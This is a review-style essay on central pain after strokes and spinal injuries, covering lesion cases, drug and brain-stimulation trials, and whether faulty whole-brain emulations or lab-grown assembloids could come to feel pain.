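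The case of a man known as Roger is the hardest test of the idea that pain needs the limbic system to be unpleasant. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* (Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues, 2015) describes him at 55, about 27 years after a viral infection destroyed 90 per cent of his insula, 99 per cent of his anterior cingulate cortex and all of his amygdala, on both sides of his brain. On four separate days, he kept his hand in water at 0 °C for as long as he could. He lasted 87 seconds on average, compared with 185 for 29 healthy men. He rated the pain 10, the maximum, in three trials and 8.7 in the fourth, and his ratings were as high for unpleasantness as for intensity. In warm water he reported almost no pain.

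The healthy men were much younger, with an average age of 29, and Roger's brain had had decades to adapt. But a person without these regions can clearly still suffer. *Roles of the insular cortex in the modulation of pain* (2009) describes two people with large insular lesions who also rated painful stimuli higher than healthy people their age did. Feinstein and colleagues suggest that the limbic regions may regulate pain more than they produce it, which would make these cases another example of disinhibition. They also point out that nobody has replicated the 1988 finding, and that those patients were tested soon after their strokes and often had damage beyond the insula. Losing the insula is evidently not enough to cause the indifference that Berthier and colleagues saw.

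### How the parts of pain come apart

The opposite of asymbolia also occurs. *Pain affect without pain sensation in a patient with a postcentral lesion* (1999) describes a 57-year-old man whose stroke had damaged the right somatosensory cortex. When researchers tested him with laser pulses, he did not feel the sensation of pain but still found the pulses unpleasant.

*Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* describes four patients who behaved as if they were in pain during epileptic seizures but reported no pain, although they were alert and in contact with the people around them. Their seizures stayed mostly within the posterior insula and the neighbouring operculum.

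| Case | Feels the sensation | Finds it unpleasant | Reacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain asymbolia | Yes | Little or not at all | Little or not at all |
| Stroke in the somatosensory cortex (1999) | No | Yes | Not reported |
| Seizures in the posterior insula | Not according to the patient | Not according to the patient | Yes |
| Roger | Yes | Yes, strongly | Yes |

Surgeons have tried to produce the first of these patterns deliberately. They placed stimulating electrodes in the anterior cingulate cortex on both sides of the brain in 24 people with chronic pain. Patients said they still had pain but that it was "not distressing" or "not worrying anymore". Four patients had recurrent seizures, which continued in two of them after the stimulation stopped.

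Destroying part of the same region has a less consistent effect. According to Feinstein and colleagues, patients often seemed less anxious about their pain after the operation, but most still had significant pain a year later. In the only two studies that measured responses to painful heat or cold afterwards, patients found the stimuli more painful and more unpleasant than before. A treatment can apparently make someone less troubled by chronic pain without making a new burn hurt less.

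### Lesions that dull pain

Damage to the insula and the parietal operculum has varied effects. Feinstein and colleagues cite some studies in which people with a lesion of the insula on one side needed a stronger stimulus to feel pain, and others in which people became oversensitive. *Insula and sensory insular cortex and somatosensory control* (2014) reports that, among 24 people tested soon after a stroke in the insula, damage to its posterior part mainly impaired the sense of temperature. *Disentangling interoception* describes a patient whose thresholds for warmth, cooling, heat pain and cold pain were all normal after an insular stroke.

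*Central representation of somatic sensations in the parietal operculum (SII) and insula* (2004) describes four patients with lesions in these areas, none of whom could feel pain when researchers pinched a fold of their skin. Two had spontaneous pain and two never did, so losing the ability to feel pain from a pinch neither prevented central pain nor guaranteed it.

Surgery for epilepsy has also shown that removing part of the insula can cause pain, even though briefly interfering with the insula can reduce pain from heat. In one experiment, researchers stimulated the insula of six patients at 150 pulses per second for 10 minutes, and it then took more heat to cause them pain. Five of them later had part of the insula removed because their seizures involved it. In three, the surgeons took out the posterior part and the operculum. Two of those three developed central pain, which occurred without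 heat, and lost their sense of temperature on the opposite side of the body.

Making someone less sensitive to painful stimuli may therefore fail to relieve their central pain. In a randomised trial of 98 people with central pain, magnetic stimulation of the posterior insula raised the temperature at which heat began to hurt, compared with sham stimulation, but did not improve their symptoms or quality of life.

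### Central pain that disappeared

Helmchen, Lindig and colleagues (2002), in *Disappearance of central thalamic pain syndrome after contralateral parietal lobe lesion*, describe a patient with thalamic pain that no treatment had relieved. The pain disappeared after the patient suffered another lesion, in the parietal lobe on the other side of the brain.

The new lesion was on the side opposite the damaged thalamus, whereas one on the same side might simply have cut the path from that thalamus to the cortex. Because of this, Helmchen and colleagues suggest that central pain depends on a balance between the two hemispheres in the circuits that link thalamus and parietal cortex, and that the second lesion restored this balance. This fits Barbosa and colleagues' observation that central pain goes with a lopsided loss of temperature sense. But this is only one patient, whose recovery may have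 coincided with the new lesion by chance.

The case does show that severe central pain can depend on tissue far from the original damage. Surgeons rely on a similar principle when they destroy overactive cells in the spinal cord or thalamus. The first lesion may start the pain, but surviving circuits must sustain it, and further damage can stop them from doing so.

### Which drugs work

If central pain comes from surviving neurons that fire too readily, drugs that make neurons fire less should help, and drugs that act on injured tissue should not. The trial results are broadly consistent with this, but the trials are few and mostly small. *Medications for Managing Central Neuropathic Pain as a Result of Underlying Conditions* (Houlind and Jensen, 2025) reviewed 38 randomised trials published since 2002. The table gives the review's main placebo-controlled results for stroke and spinal cord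 injury, along with the earlier trial in *Lamotrigine for central poststroke pain* (2001). The result by dose for that earlier trial comes from *Framework for headache management in pediatric patients with stroke and cerebrovascular lesions*.

| Drug | Patients | Result compared with placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Amitriptyline | Spinal cord injury (2007) | Less pain only in patients with more symptoms of depression |
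| Amitriptyline | Spinal cord injury (2017) | Less pain after three weeks |
| Lamotrigine | 30 people with central post-stroke pain (2001) | Less pain at 200 milligrams a day, but not at lower doses |
| Lamotrigine | Spinal cord injury (2017) | Less pain after three weeks, with no clear difference from amitriptyline |
| Pregabalin | 137 people with spinal cord injury (2006) | Less pain after 12 weeks |
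| Pregabalin | 220 people with below-level pain (2013) | Less pain after 16 weeks |
| Duloxetine | Stroke or spinal cord injury (2011) | No clear fall in pain intensity |
| Duloxetine | Central post-stroke pain (2023) | Less pain after four weeks |
| Levetiracetam | Spinal cord injury (2009) | No benefit |
| Levetiracetam | Central post-stroke pain (2013) | No benefit |
| Tramadol | Spinal cord injury (2009) | Less pain after four weeks |

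Both pregabalin trials in the table recruited only people with spinal cord injuries. For central post-stroke pain, the American Stroke Association recommends amitriptyline and lamotrigine first and pregabalin second, according to *Pain Treatment Strategy and Readmission Rates for Medicare Beneficiaries Post-Acute Ischemic Stroke*. *Lamotrigine for central poststroke pain* notes that at the time of its trial, amitriptyline was the only oral drug that had worked in a randomised trial for this condition.

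Lamotrigine makes neurons less excitable, so its success suggests that excitability contributes to the pain. But levetiracetam, another epilepsy drug, failed in both conditions, so a drug that prevents seizures does not necessarily relieve central pain. Amitriptyline is even less informative about the cause of the pain, because it acts on several transmitters and channels at once. In the 2007 trial, it relieved pain better than the placebo only in people with more symptoms of depression, so some of the relief may have come from improved mood.

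Two drugs with narrower actions provide more useful evidence. Baclofen activates GABA-B receptors, which worked abnormally in the thalamus of mice with spinothalamic lesions. In a 2018 trial in people with spinal cord injuries, it reduced pain more than a placebo did for at least eight hours, as we would expect if the pain involves too little inhibition. Ketamine blocks the NMDA receptors that start central sensitization. Patients with spinal cord injuries who received a week of ketamine infusions along with the drug gabapentin had less pain than those given gabapentin and a placebo, both during that week and for two weeks afterwards, but not by the third. NMDA receptors therefore seem to help maintain the pain in some people, but blocking them for a week does not repair the fault that brings it back.

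Houlind and Jensen report that anti-inflammatory drugs such as ibuprofen have no proven effect on central pain. This doesn't prove that the drugs fail, but we would expect them to, because they reduce the chemicals that excite nociceptors in inflamed tissue, and a hand that hurts after a stroke usually isn't inflamed.

Opioids are a less clear-cut case. Tramadol worked in the 2009 trial, but it raises serotonin and noradrenaline as well as acting on opioid receptors. For strong opioids, the best recent figures cover all kinds of neuropathic pain. *Pharmacotherapy and Non-invasive Neuromodulation for Neuropathic Pain* (Soliman, Moisset and Ferraro, 2025) describes treatment outcomes in general as modest. Oslo University Hospital's summary of the results (2025) gives opioids a number needed to treat of 5.9 and a number needed to harm of 15.4. This means that for every 100 patients given opioids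 instead of a placebo, about 17 more benefit and six or seven more are harmed. Italian guidelines described in *Central Poststroke Pain* list strong opioids as a third-line treatment, whereas they would be an obvious choice for a broken leg.

### Stimulating the brain

Electrodes over the motor cortex appear to relieve central post-stroke pain better than any drug, but hardly any of the evidence comes from trials with a sham condition. *Neuromodulation approaches and applications in the management of post-stroke pain* (Cox, Wood and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 191 patients with this condition in which 64 per cent responded and pain fell by about half on average. In a study of several kinds of neuropathic pain, the chance of a significant reduction after the implant was about 41 per cent, but 39 per cent of patients had substantial relief after the electrodes were inserted and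 before they were switched on. The best-controlled study in central post-stroke pain found lower pain scores with the current on than off, but in only six patients.

Relief may also depend on which connections have survived. Cox and colleagues report that motor cortex stimulation reduces pain only if the fibres between the thalamus and the cortex are intact. In a study of magnetic stimulation in 22 stroke patients, those whose fibres were in better condition had more relief. The brain's own opioids seem to matter too. Motor cortex stimulation raises their levels in the periaqueductal grey and the cingulate cortex, and relief was greater in patients who had more opioid binding in the periaqueductal grey, insula and thalamus before surgery. This is surprising, given the poor record of opioid drugs. Opioids may help only when the brain releases them in particular places.

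Magnetic stimulation through the skull is safer and easier to test. *Development of repetitive transcranial magnetic stimulation for central poststroke pain* cites a meta-analysis of six randomised trials, with 288 patients, in which the stimulation relieved central post-stroke pain better than a placebo. Individual trials are less encouraging. In one, 17 patients received stimulation of the motor cortex, stimulation of the secondary somatosensory cortex and sham stimulation. Pain fell by 17 to 20 per cent in the short term after all three, so most of the relief was probably a placebo effect. Another trial, in 21 patients, stimulated an area further forward in the brain and found no advantage over sham stimulation. For neuropathic pain in general, Oslo University Hospital's summary gives a number needed to treat of 4.2, slightly better than for opioids, with very little harm.

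Deep brain stimulation has the weakest record. Two American trials, with 196 and 50 patients, failed to show that at least half of people with chronic pain would have at least 50 per cent relief after a year. After two years, the larger trial counted 18 successes, which was 60 per cent of the 30 patients who remained but only 9 per cent of the 196 who had started. Results after stroke are often worse than for other pain. In a German study, only two of 11 patients with post-stroke pain went on to have a permanent implant. A 2025 study of 39 patients with central post-stroke pain that drugs had not relieved was more favourable, with a worthwhile benefit in 36 per cent, but it had no sham condition.

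Electrical stimulation of the ventral striatum, a region involved in reward and motivation, also affected the intensity of pain and the emotional response to it differently. In a blinded trial, 10 patients with post-stroke pain had three months of real stimulation and three of sham. Real stimulation did not reduce the intensity of their pain or their disability, but they were less depressed and the pain affected them less emotionally.

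### A man whose sense of temperature came back

*Analgesia in conjunction with normalisation of thermal sensation following deep brain stimulation* (Pickering, Thornton and colleagues, 2009) reports that one patient's pain eased and his sense of temperature returned to normal after deep brain stimulation. He was a 56-year-old man whose stroke five years earlier had damaged the right insula, parts of the parietal and temporal lobes, and part of the thalamus. Before the treatment, he felt as if he had frostbite down his whole left side. He could hardly bear clothes on it, yet he was bad at detecting touch, warmth and cold there. Strong opioids, pregabalin and tricyclic antidepressants had given him little relief.

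The surgeons placed an electrode next to the periaqueductal grey. Six weeks later, his pain had fallen from 10 out of 10 to 4. His sense of temperature on the left had returned almost to normal, and he could feel a filament pressing on his left arm with 0.6 grams of force, compared with 21 grams before. If the stimulation stopped, the pain returned within minutes.

After four months, the electrode's resistance had almost doubled, so it was delivering less current. His pain was back at 10 and his sense of temperature on the left was poor again, but he had kept his improved sensitivity to the filament. When the doctors turned up the stimulation, the pain eased again, but the benefit faded over the following year.

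Some of the man's numbness must have come from circuits that the stroke had disturbed but not destroyed, because dead neurons could not have recovered in six weeks and failed again at four months. Pickering and colleagues suggest that the stimulation corrected abnormal rhythms in the thalamus, allowing normal temperature signals through, and that these signals relieved the pain. They doubt that opioid release explains the relief, because opioids should have made him less sensitive to painful heat, and he became more sensitive.

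The causation could also run the other way, since severe pain might make it hard to notice a slight change in temperature. The man also knew when he was receiving stimulation. A small study that Cox and colleagues describe gives the idea modest support. After five sessions of magnetic stimulation, the average pain of 14 patients with central post-stroke pain fell only from 7.0 to 6.3, but those who became better at detecting warmth tended to have more relief.

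### When damage causes pain, and when it removes it

Damage is most likely to cause central pain when it interrupts the pathway for pain and temperature between the spinal cord and the posterior insula, but leaves enough of the system working beyond or beside the lesion that it can still produce an experience of pain. The surviving part has lost some of its normal input or restraint.

Damage that misses that pathway, or affects only the pathway for touch, usually leaves pain unchanged. The limbic regions are harder to classify, because losing them made the patients with asymbolia indifferent to pain, but Roger, who had lost far more, found pain at least as unpleasant as other people do.

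Damage abolishes a pain only if it removes something that pain depends on. A lesion that blocks the signal from a pinch will end the pain of pinching, but it may leave central pain untouched or even cause it. Central pain stops only if the damage reaches the circuits that sustain it, which may lie in the opposite hemisphere. Doctors can't yet reliably identify those circuits in a given patient, which is one reason the same operation or electrode can end one patient's pain but not help another patient.

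## How an emulation could contain the same faults

When a stroke destroys the fibres that lead to part of the thalamus, the surviving neurons there lose their input. Neurons in a brain emulation would lack the same input if its builders failed to trace those fibres. Most other faults that may cause central pain also have counterparts in software, but a model can contain them only if it includes the biology that goes wrong. Existing models include little of it, and none reproduces the human pathway from the spinal cord to the insula.

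### What researchers have modelled so far

The most complete models are of the fruit fly. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) describes a March 2026 demonstration by the company Eon Systems, in which a model of a fly's 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses made a simulated body walk and groom its antennae. In September, researchers released a map of the male fly's brain and nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* (2026) calls it the largest brain map to date.

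Amateurs soon connected the map to video games, and one Reddit user suggested that people were torturing the virtual fly. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) replies that virtual fly brains are not conscious. He also found that most of the demonstrations whose code he could locate did not run the full loop from sensation to movement.

Mineault explains how much of these models is guesswork. A wiring map gives the number of synapses between two neurons, but not how strong or fast they are, or how easily each neuron fires. In an influential 2024 model of the fly brain, every neuron had the same electrical properties. The researchers set the strength of each connection by multiplying its number of synapses by a single constant, which they found by trial and error.

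A newer fly model includes more of the body. Researchers linked the fly's nerve cord to 96 leg muscles and to thousands of bristles and other receptors, according to the Chinese news report *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026). But flies have no thalamus or spinothalamic tract, so we would learn little about central pain in people even from a perfect fly emulation.

Zanichelli and colleagues describe only proofs of concept for mice and humans. Some models reproduce cortical circuits in fine electrical detail, but use wiring inferred by algorithms. Others approach the size of a human brain, but use much simpler neurons and are meant to test whether computers can run them. The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, which contains about 120,000 neurons and is not part of the spinothalamic pathway.

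Researchers have also built small models of pain itself. The 1981 model that Lang and colleagues describe runs from the skin through the thalamus to the cortex, but its designers left out lateral inhibition, in which neurons inhibit their neighbours, to keep the model simple. It therefore lacks one form of the inhibition whose loss may cause central pain.

### A human pain pathway grown in a dish

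The closest thing to a working copy of the human pathway is made of living cells. In April 2025, Sergiu Pașca's laboratory at Stanford reported in *Nature* that it had grown four organoids, small balls of neural tissue that develop from stem cells, and fused them into a chain called an assembloid. The organoids represent the sensory neurons beside the spine, the dorsal spinal cord, the thalamus and the somatosensory cortex (Goldman, 2025, *By re-creating neural pathway in dish*). Each had close to a million cells. After about 100 days side by side, they had connected, and waves of activity spontaneously travelled from the sensory organoid to the cortical one. Putting capsaicin on the sensory organoid triggered waves immediately.

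The researchers then altered a sodium channel called NaV1.7, which is found mainly in sensory neurons. Some people with mutations in this channel have extreme pain, and others can't feel pain at all. *Human assembloid model of the ascending neural sensory pathway* reports that an overactive version of the channel made activity across the assembloid too synchronised. When the channel was removed, the sensory neurons still fired in response to a painful chemical, but the rest of the chain no longer responded in a coordinated way. Changing one channel at the start of the pathway therefore changed activity throughout it, and a single wrong parameter in an emulation's software might do the same.

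Pașca says the assembloids feel no pain, because other brain centres would have to process the signals first. The pain researcher Kirsty Bannister told The Scientist that assembloids "cannot model the pain experience" and that they lack the pathways through which the brain sends signals back to the spinal cord. In Michigan Public's *Brain organoids are helping researchers, but their use also creates unease* (2026), the bioethicist Alta Charo argues that there is no suffering without the circuitry for emotional aversion.

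The evidence from patients supports Pașca's conclusion. The chain has no insula, and it ends in tissue that resembles the somatosensory cortex, where electrical stimulation causes tingling but not pain. Charo's argument is harder to apply, because nobody knows exactly which circuitry aversion needs. The patient known as Roger still found pain intensely unpleasant after losing nearly all the regions that researchers usually link to its emotional side.

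In November 2025, scientists and ethicists discussed the same question at the Asilomar Conference, which Pașca helped to organise. The conference's report, *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research* (2026), describes current organoids as unlikely to suffer, partly because they lack the connections between thalamus and cortex that many researchers think consciousness requires. That reason is weaker for Pașca's assembloid, which has a thalamic organoid connected to a cortical one, although this simple relay is far from the two-way loops of a real brain. The report's other reasons still apply, since the assembloid has no body to sense or regulate.

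Larger assembloids might be different. In Live Science's *Tiny 'brains' grown in the lab could become conscious and feel pain*, a researcher named Lavazza says that an assembloid with the right circuitry could feasibly feel pain even without pain-sensing neurons. This is consistent with painful seizures, which need no signal of harm from the body. In Stanford Law School's *As Brain Organoid Science Grows More Complex, So Do the Questions*, Henry Greely, a co-organiser of the conference, says that 20 connected organoids could be about the size of a mouse brain, and that mice almost certainly feel pain. Twenty organoids like Pașca's would have about 20 million cells, compared with roughly 70 million neurons in a mouse, so they would not yet match a mouse brain, though that scale is within reach. An assembloid of that size would also need the right connections to feel pain.

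Assembloids also model disinhibition poorly. The review *Diencephalic organoids* notes that current models of the thalamus and cortex still lack the inhibitory neurons of the reticular nucleus, and that thalamic organoids don't form separate nuclei. Researchers therefore can't yet use these models to test whether damage at the back of the thalamus causes pain through disinhibition.

### Five faults and their counterparts in software

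To map a brain's wiring, researchers preserve the brain chemically after death, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. The third column of the table indicates whether such a scan would show the correct value.

| Fault | Corresponding software error | Would a structural scan show the correct value? | Evidence from patients |
|---|---|---|---|
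| Missing or cut tract | Untraced fibres, or a model that leaves out the spinal cord | Mostly, if someone checks the tracing | Strong evidence that it contributes to central pain, but also that it is often not enough |
| Too few or too weak inhibitory connections | Missed synapses, wrong strengths, or inhibitory neurons labelled as excitatory | Partly: it shows the number of synapses better than their strength | Moderate |
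| Wrong chloride gradient | Wrong reversal potential for GABA | No | Weak in people, much stronger in rodents |
| Wrong ion-channel densities | Neurons that fire too easily, or in the wrong pattern | No, unless the scan also labels the channels | Strong for inherited faults in sensory nerves, weaker for central pain |
| Plasticity that raises responsiveness when input is absent | A rule that keeps increasing a neuron's sensitivity to make up for lost input | No | Indirect |

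**A missing or cut tract.** A structural scan shows wiring best, but long fibres are hard to follow. If each slice is 30 nanometres thick, a fibre crosses about 333,000 slices per centimetre. Tracing software that lost a fibre only once in every million slices would still break about 28 per cent of fibres in each centimetre, and someone would have to find and repair the breaks. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, report signs that even the map of a fruit fly larva's brain has missing synapses.

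A model could lack the small piece of tissue that a painful stroke damages and still count as a whole-brain model. Zanichelli and colleagues give two definitions of a whole-brain model in a web version of their report, and even the stricter one requires only 95 per cent of the neurons across 95 per cent of the brain's volume. The typical painful lesion in the study by Sprenger and colleagues took up less than 0.1 per cent of the volume of a human brain, which is 1 to 1.5 million cubic millimetres.

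Builders could also cut the tract on purpose. An emulation of only the thalamus and the insula would lack all the input that normally arrives from the spinal cord, even if every modelled neuron was correct.

**Weak inhibition.** An electron microscope can show where synapses are, but little about which transmitters and receptors they use. If the builders labelled a GABA neuron as excitatory, the model would lose that neuron's inhibition and gain excitation. Clinical evidence that losing inhibition could matter includes the burning that volunteers feel from cool objects during a nerve block, and the relief that baclofen gave people with spinal cord injuries. Neither result shows which inhibitory connections a model would have to get right.

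**The chloride gradient.** In the 2024 fly model, an inhibitory connection is a negative number, so chloride buildup can't make it excite a neuron. A more realistic model would include the reversal potential, which its builders could get wrong. In the simulation by Prescott and colleagues, an error of 15 millivolts was enough to remove almost all inhibition.

A scan of preserved tissue can't show how much chloride the living neurons contained. Expansion microscopy swells the tissue so that an ordinary light microscope can resolve its synapses, and it can also label chosen proteins. Researchers could use it to measure the chloride pump KCC2, but they would still have to estimate the chloride concentration from the amount of KCC2.

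**Ion-channel densities.** The same problem applies to the channels that determine how easily a neuron fires. Giving all neurons the same simple properties avoids some faults, because a basic model neuron has no T-type calcium channels and can't produce the bursts they cause. But it also removes real differences between neurons. In people, the clearest evidence that a faulty channel can cause pain comes from NaV1.7, which mainly affects nerves outside the brain. The evidence for channels in the brain is weaker, and comes mostly from rats and the modest success of lamotrigine.

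**Plasticity without input.** Real neurons often become more responsive when their input falls, which helps to keep their activity steady. A programmer might write such a rule like this:

new gain = old gain + rate × (target activity − old gain × input)

With an input of 1 and a target of 1, the gain stays at 1. If the input drops to 0.1, the gain rises to 10, because 10 × 0.1 restores the target. If the normal input then returns, the neuron's activity starts at 10 instead of 1. With no input, the gain rises forever unless the programmer sets a limit.

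A 2014 model of phantom limb pain was based on a similar assumption, that a long fall in input lowers the threshold for pain signals. Simulated amputation increased spontaneous activity in the model, but Lang and colleagues point out that such strong assumptions made this result predictable. The best clinical evidence for such a process is the delay before many patients develop central pain, but the delay doesn't reveal the rule that their circuits follow. A scan wouldn't reveal it either, because it captures the brain at a single moment.

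### Faithful copies, faulty copies and missing bodies

An accurate copy of the brain of someone with central pain might include whatever causes the pain, so an emulation could have central pain without containing any error. Linssen and Koene define fidelity as how well the model's behaviour matches the original person's. By that measure, a copy that never reported the person's burning pain would be less faithful.

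Whether the copy would have the fault depends on where the pain comes from. If overactive cells in the spinal cord drive it, as they seem to in some of the patients treated by Falci and colleagues, an emulation of the brain alone might omit the cause. If it depends on ordinary signals from a limb, as the nerve-block study suggests, the pain might not appear until someone connected the copy to a virtual body. Shores (2011) argues in *Misbehaving Machines* that an emulation would gradually develop differently from its original, so its pain need not follow the same course as the patient's.

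If a copy of a healthy brain is faulty, the original person had no pain to warn the builders. They could compare the model with recordings of the person's brain, but Zanichelli and colleagues note that passive recordings often fit many different sets of parameters. The earlier threshold model of a dorsal horn neuron shows how this could hide a fault. Suppose the builders check only that light touch produces no output. The correct neuron, in which excitation exceeds inhibition by 0.5, and a faulty one, in which the difference is 1, both pass this check, but a pinch produces an output of 1 in the correct neuron and 3 in the faulty one.

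Normal behaviour is not a reliable check either. *The digital sphinx* (Tuthill, 2026) describes a model that connects a worm's wiring to a fly's body. An artificial neural network learned to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements, and the fly walked realistically, although the combination was biologically meaningless. Similar training could make an emulation move and speak normally even if its pain circuits were wrong.

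Even a correct copy of a healthy brain could develop a fault if it had no body. The closest human parallel is a severe spinal cord injury, which can cause below-level pain. But even a person with a complete injury still receives signals from the face, the eyes and some internal organs, while an emulation might receive nothing. Losing more input may not be worse, since more severe injuries don't clearly cause more below-level pain. The outcome would also depend on the plasticity rules. In the example above, the gain would start to rise as soon as the input stopped.

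Connecting an emulation to a body would help only if the body's signals were realistic. A human body has far more receptors than a fly's, including those in the gut and the blood vessels. Zanichelli and colleagues report that builders don't yet routinely connect their models to bodies and environments.

### Slow injuries and instant errors

Central pain often takes weeks or months to develop, while an early emulation might run for only a few seconds of simulated time. It might also lack plasticity. Eon's fly can't form memories, and Zanichelli and colleagues' short definition of a minimal brain emulation doesn't require the ability to learn. If pain develops because surviving neurons slowly adapt to an injury, a model with fixed connections could not develop it that way.

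Low numerical precision could have the same effect by accident. Linssen and Koene note that some models store values in only eight bits, which allows 256 levels. If those levels cover gains from 0 to 10, neighbouring values are about 0.04 apart. A rule for raising the gain by a millionth at each step would then change nothing, because the computer would round every result back to the old value.

But an error in an emulation can immediately put a circuit into a state that a patient's nervous system takes months to reach. Neurons may lose their chloride pumps gradually after an injury, whereas a programmer can enter the wrong chloride reversal potential before the model first runs. Some biological changes are also fast, such as the one that lets a thalamic neuron fire in bursts once it loses its excitation. A short run with plasticity switched off therefore prevents slow changes, but not faults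 already in the model.

The length of a run should be measured in simulated time. An emulation that ran 100 times as fast as a real brain would simulate three months in about 22 hours. If it had realistic plasticity and its builders left it running overnight, it could undergo more than a month of changes before they returned.

### Local strokes and widespread errors

A stroke damages one place, but a modelling error may affect every neuron. How these errors combine depends on whether they are random. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 excitatory and 1,000 inhibitory synapses of similar size, and the strength of each is wrong by about 50 per cent in a random direction. Most of the errors cancel, so total excitation and total inhibition are each off by only about 1.6 per cent. Because the two totals nearly balance, the difference between them would be off by more, about 8 per cent with the values in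 the threshold model.

Errors in the same direction don't cancel. The next table shows their effect on the same model, with a touch strength of 1, a pinch strength of 4 and a threshold of 1. The numbers are invented.

| Synapses that the scan misses | Excitation | Inhibition | Output for touch | Output for pinch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 20 per cent of both kinds | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.6 |
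| 20 per cent of excitatory synapses | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 per cent of inhibitory synapses | 2 | 1.2 | 0 | 2.2 |
| 40 per cent of inhibitory synapses | 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 3.4 |

Missing a fifth of the synapses could therefore weaken the response to a pinch, eliminate it or more than double it. Builders would need to know which kind of synapse their method tends to miss, as well as how many.

A large error throughout the model would probably be easy to notice, because the whole emulation might fall silent or behave as if having a seizure. Smaller widespread errors are harder to compare with a stroke. Central pain tends to accompany a loss of temperature sense that is worse on one side of the body, so an error that affected both halves of the model equally might be less likely to cause the same kind of pain. But it would be unsafe to rely on this, because the NaV1.7 mutations affect sensory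 neurons all over the body and can still cause extreme pain.

Some errors would be local. If several adjacent slices tore during scanning, the model could lose every fibre that crossed the gap. Because the model would have no dying or inflamed tissue around the gap, this might resemble a surgeon's clean cut, which is less likely to cause pain than a stroke or a crush injury. But if tracing software lost only some of the fibres in a tract, the tract would still partly work, and researchers have no clinical cases of such partial damage without the injury that normally accompanies it.

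## Whether the inference to emulations holds, and which precautions it supports

An emulation with one of these faults would have abnormal activity in its pain circuits. To conclude that it could also be in pain, for the same reasons as patients, we need four claims to be true:

1. Faults in the human brain or spinal cord can cause pain in a part of the body that is unharmed.
2. The cause of the pain is the pattern of activity in the nervous tissue that remains.
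3. An error could give a detailed emulation the same pattern of activity.
4. That pattern would be enough for the emulation to feel pain.

Doctors have good evidence for the first two claims, some for the third and almost none for the fourth.

### Pain in an unharmed part of the body

There is strong evidence that a fault in the brain can make an unharmed hand hurt. In the nerve-block study, numbing the painful limb ended most patients' pain, but the trouble still began in the brain. Either the limb was sending signals that a healthy brain would have treated as harmless, or the stroke had made the limb's nerves overexcitable. Painful seizures support the same conclusion, because they need no signal of harm from a limb.

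At most about a quarter of people whose stroke damages the thalamus's main sensory relay develop central pain. A similar fault in an emulation might therefore cause pain but need not, and the inference from human cases doesn't establish how likely the pain is.

Dead neurons send no signals, so the pain must come from neurons that survive. In the man who felt frostbitten after his stroke, the pain closely followed the activity of these surviving neurons. It returned within minutes whenever the electrical stimulation of his brain stopped, far too quickly for tissue to have died.

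Central pain may have a chemical cause that an emulation might lack. In rats with spinal cord injuries, immune cells in the thalamus become reactive, and an antibody that calmed these cells also made the rats less sensitive. But the antibody made the neurons respond less too, so the chemistry probably affects pain by changing how neurons fire. An emulation could have the same firing without any immune cells, and it might still feel pain if chemistry matters only through its effect on firing, though nobody has shown that it does.

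No one can specify the neural pattern that corresponds to central pain. The slow brain rhythms that some researchers link to it also occur in people with tinnitus or Parkinson's disease, and very different faults can make a neuron respond in the same way. Someone building an emulation therefore couldn't search it for this pattern or confirm that the pattern was absent.

### Whether errors could produce the same activity

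Most faults that may cause central pain have a counterpart in an emulation, such as fibres that were never traced or a chloride gradient set to the wrong value. But pain is an organised state, so we might expect mistakes to produce noise or silence far more often than pain. Even electrical stimulation deep in the brain, for example, rarely causes pain.

But a stroke isn't precise either. A clot kills whatever tissue the blocked vessel fed, and the patient may be left with a burning hand that hurts when it touches something cold, because the surviving brain provides the organisation needed for pain. A detailed emulation of a person would also contain that organisation, so a crude error might be enough to cause pain. Existing models contain much less of it, so the objection seems right for them.

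Builders would probably also run many faulty versions before they had a good one. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine that in 2080 a company builds an emulation named Emma from scans of thousands of volunteers. Many of her parameters start at the average of the volunteers' values, and her processing is at first highly dysfunctional. Engineers adjust her connections by trial and error. After the equivalent of several million years of brain activity, she resembles someone who is dreaming or psychotic, and plausibly has sensations and emotions. Making her coherent takes the equivalent of about another million years. This is a reasonable picture of how people debug a system they don't understand, though Bradley and Saad don't offer it as a forecast.

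Building an emulation from measurements averaged across people could create a fault. Suppose a circuit's response equals the number of receptors it has multiplied by the strength of each. One healthy volunteer has 4 units of receptors with a strength of 1, and another has 1 unit with a strength of 4, so both circuits respond at 4. A circuit built from their averages has 2.5 units with a strength of 2.5, so it responds at 6.25, which is 56 per cent more than either volunteer's circuit.

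### Whether the activity would be enough for pain

Functionalists think that a mental state is defined by its role in a system. Pain, for example, is whatever state makes the system withdraw from harm, attend to an injury and want the state to end. If they are right, a computer with the right organisation can be in pain. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, quotes Sandberg as accepting that brain emulation depends on functionalism and on "non-organicism", the view that a mind doesn't need living matter. Sandberg sees attempts at emulation partly as a way to test such assumptions.

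Patients with central pain can feel pain in a hand that is not damaged, which is a problem for a simple functionalism that defines pain as the state that bodily damage causes. A functionalist can answer that the patient is in the state that damage normally causes, and that this state still has its usual effects. The same answer would apply to an emulation whose pain came from a programming error.

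The philosopher David Chalmers argues that the material a brain is made of doesn't affect what it feels, as long as its organisation stays the same. His argument can be applied to a woman with central pain in her leg, whose surgeons replace her neurons, a few at a time, with silicon chips that respond to every signal just as the neurons did. Because the organisation of her brain never changes, she goes on saying that her leg burns. If she felt nothing by the end, and her pain had fallen from 10 to 0 over ten rounds of surgery, at least one round must have lowered it by a point or more. The surgeons could keep both the neurons and the chips from that round and switch between them. Her pain would rise and fall with the switch, but she would never notice, even though she is rational and paying attention to her leg. Chalmers finds this very hard to believe, and concludes that the silicon brain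 would feel what the original felt.

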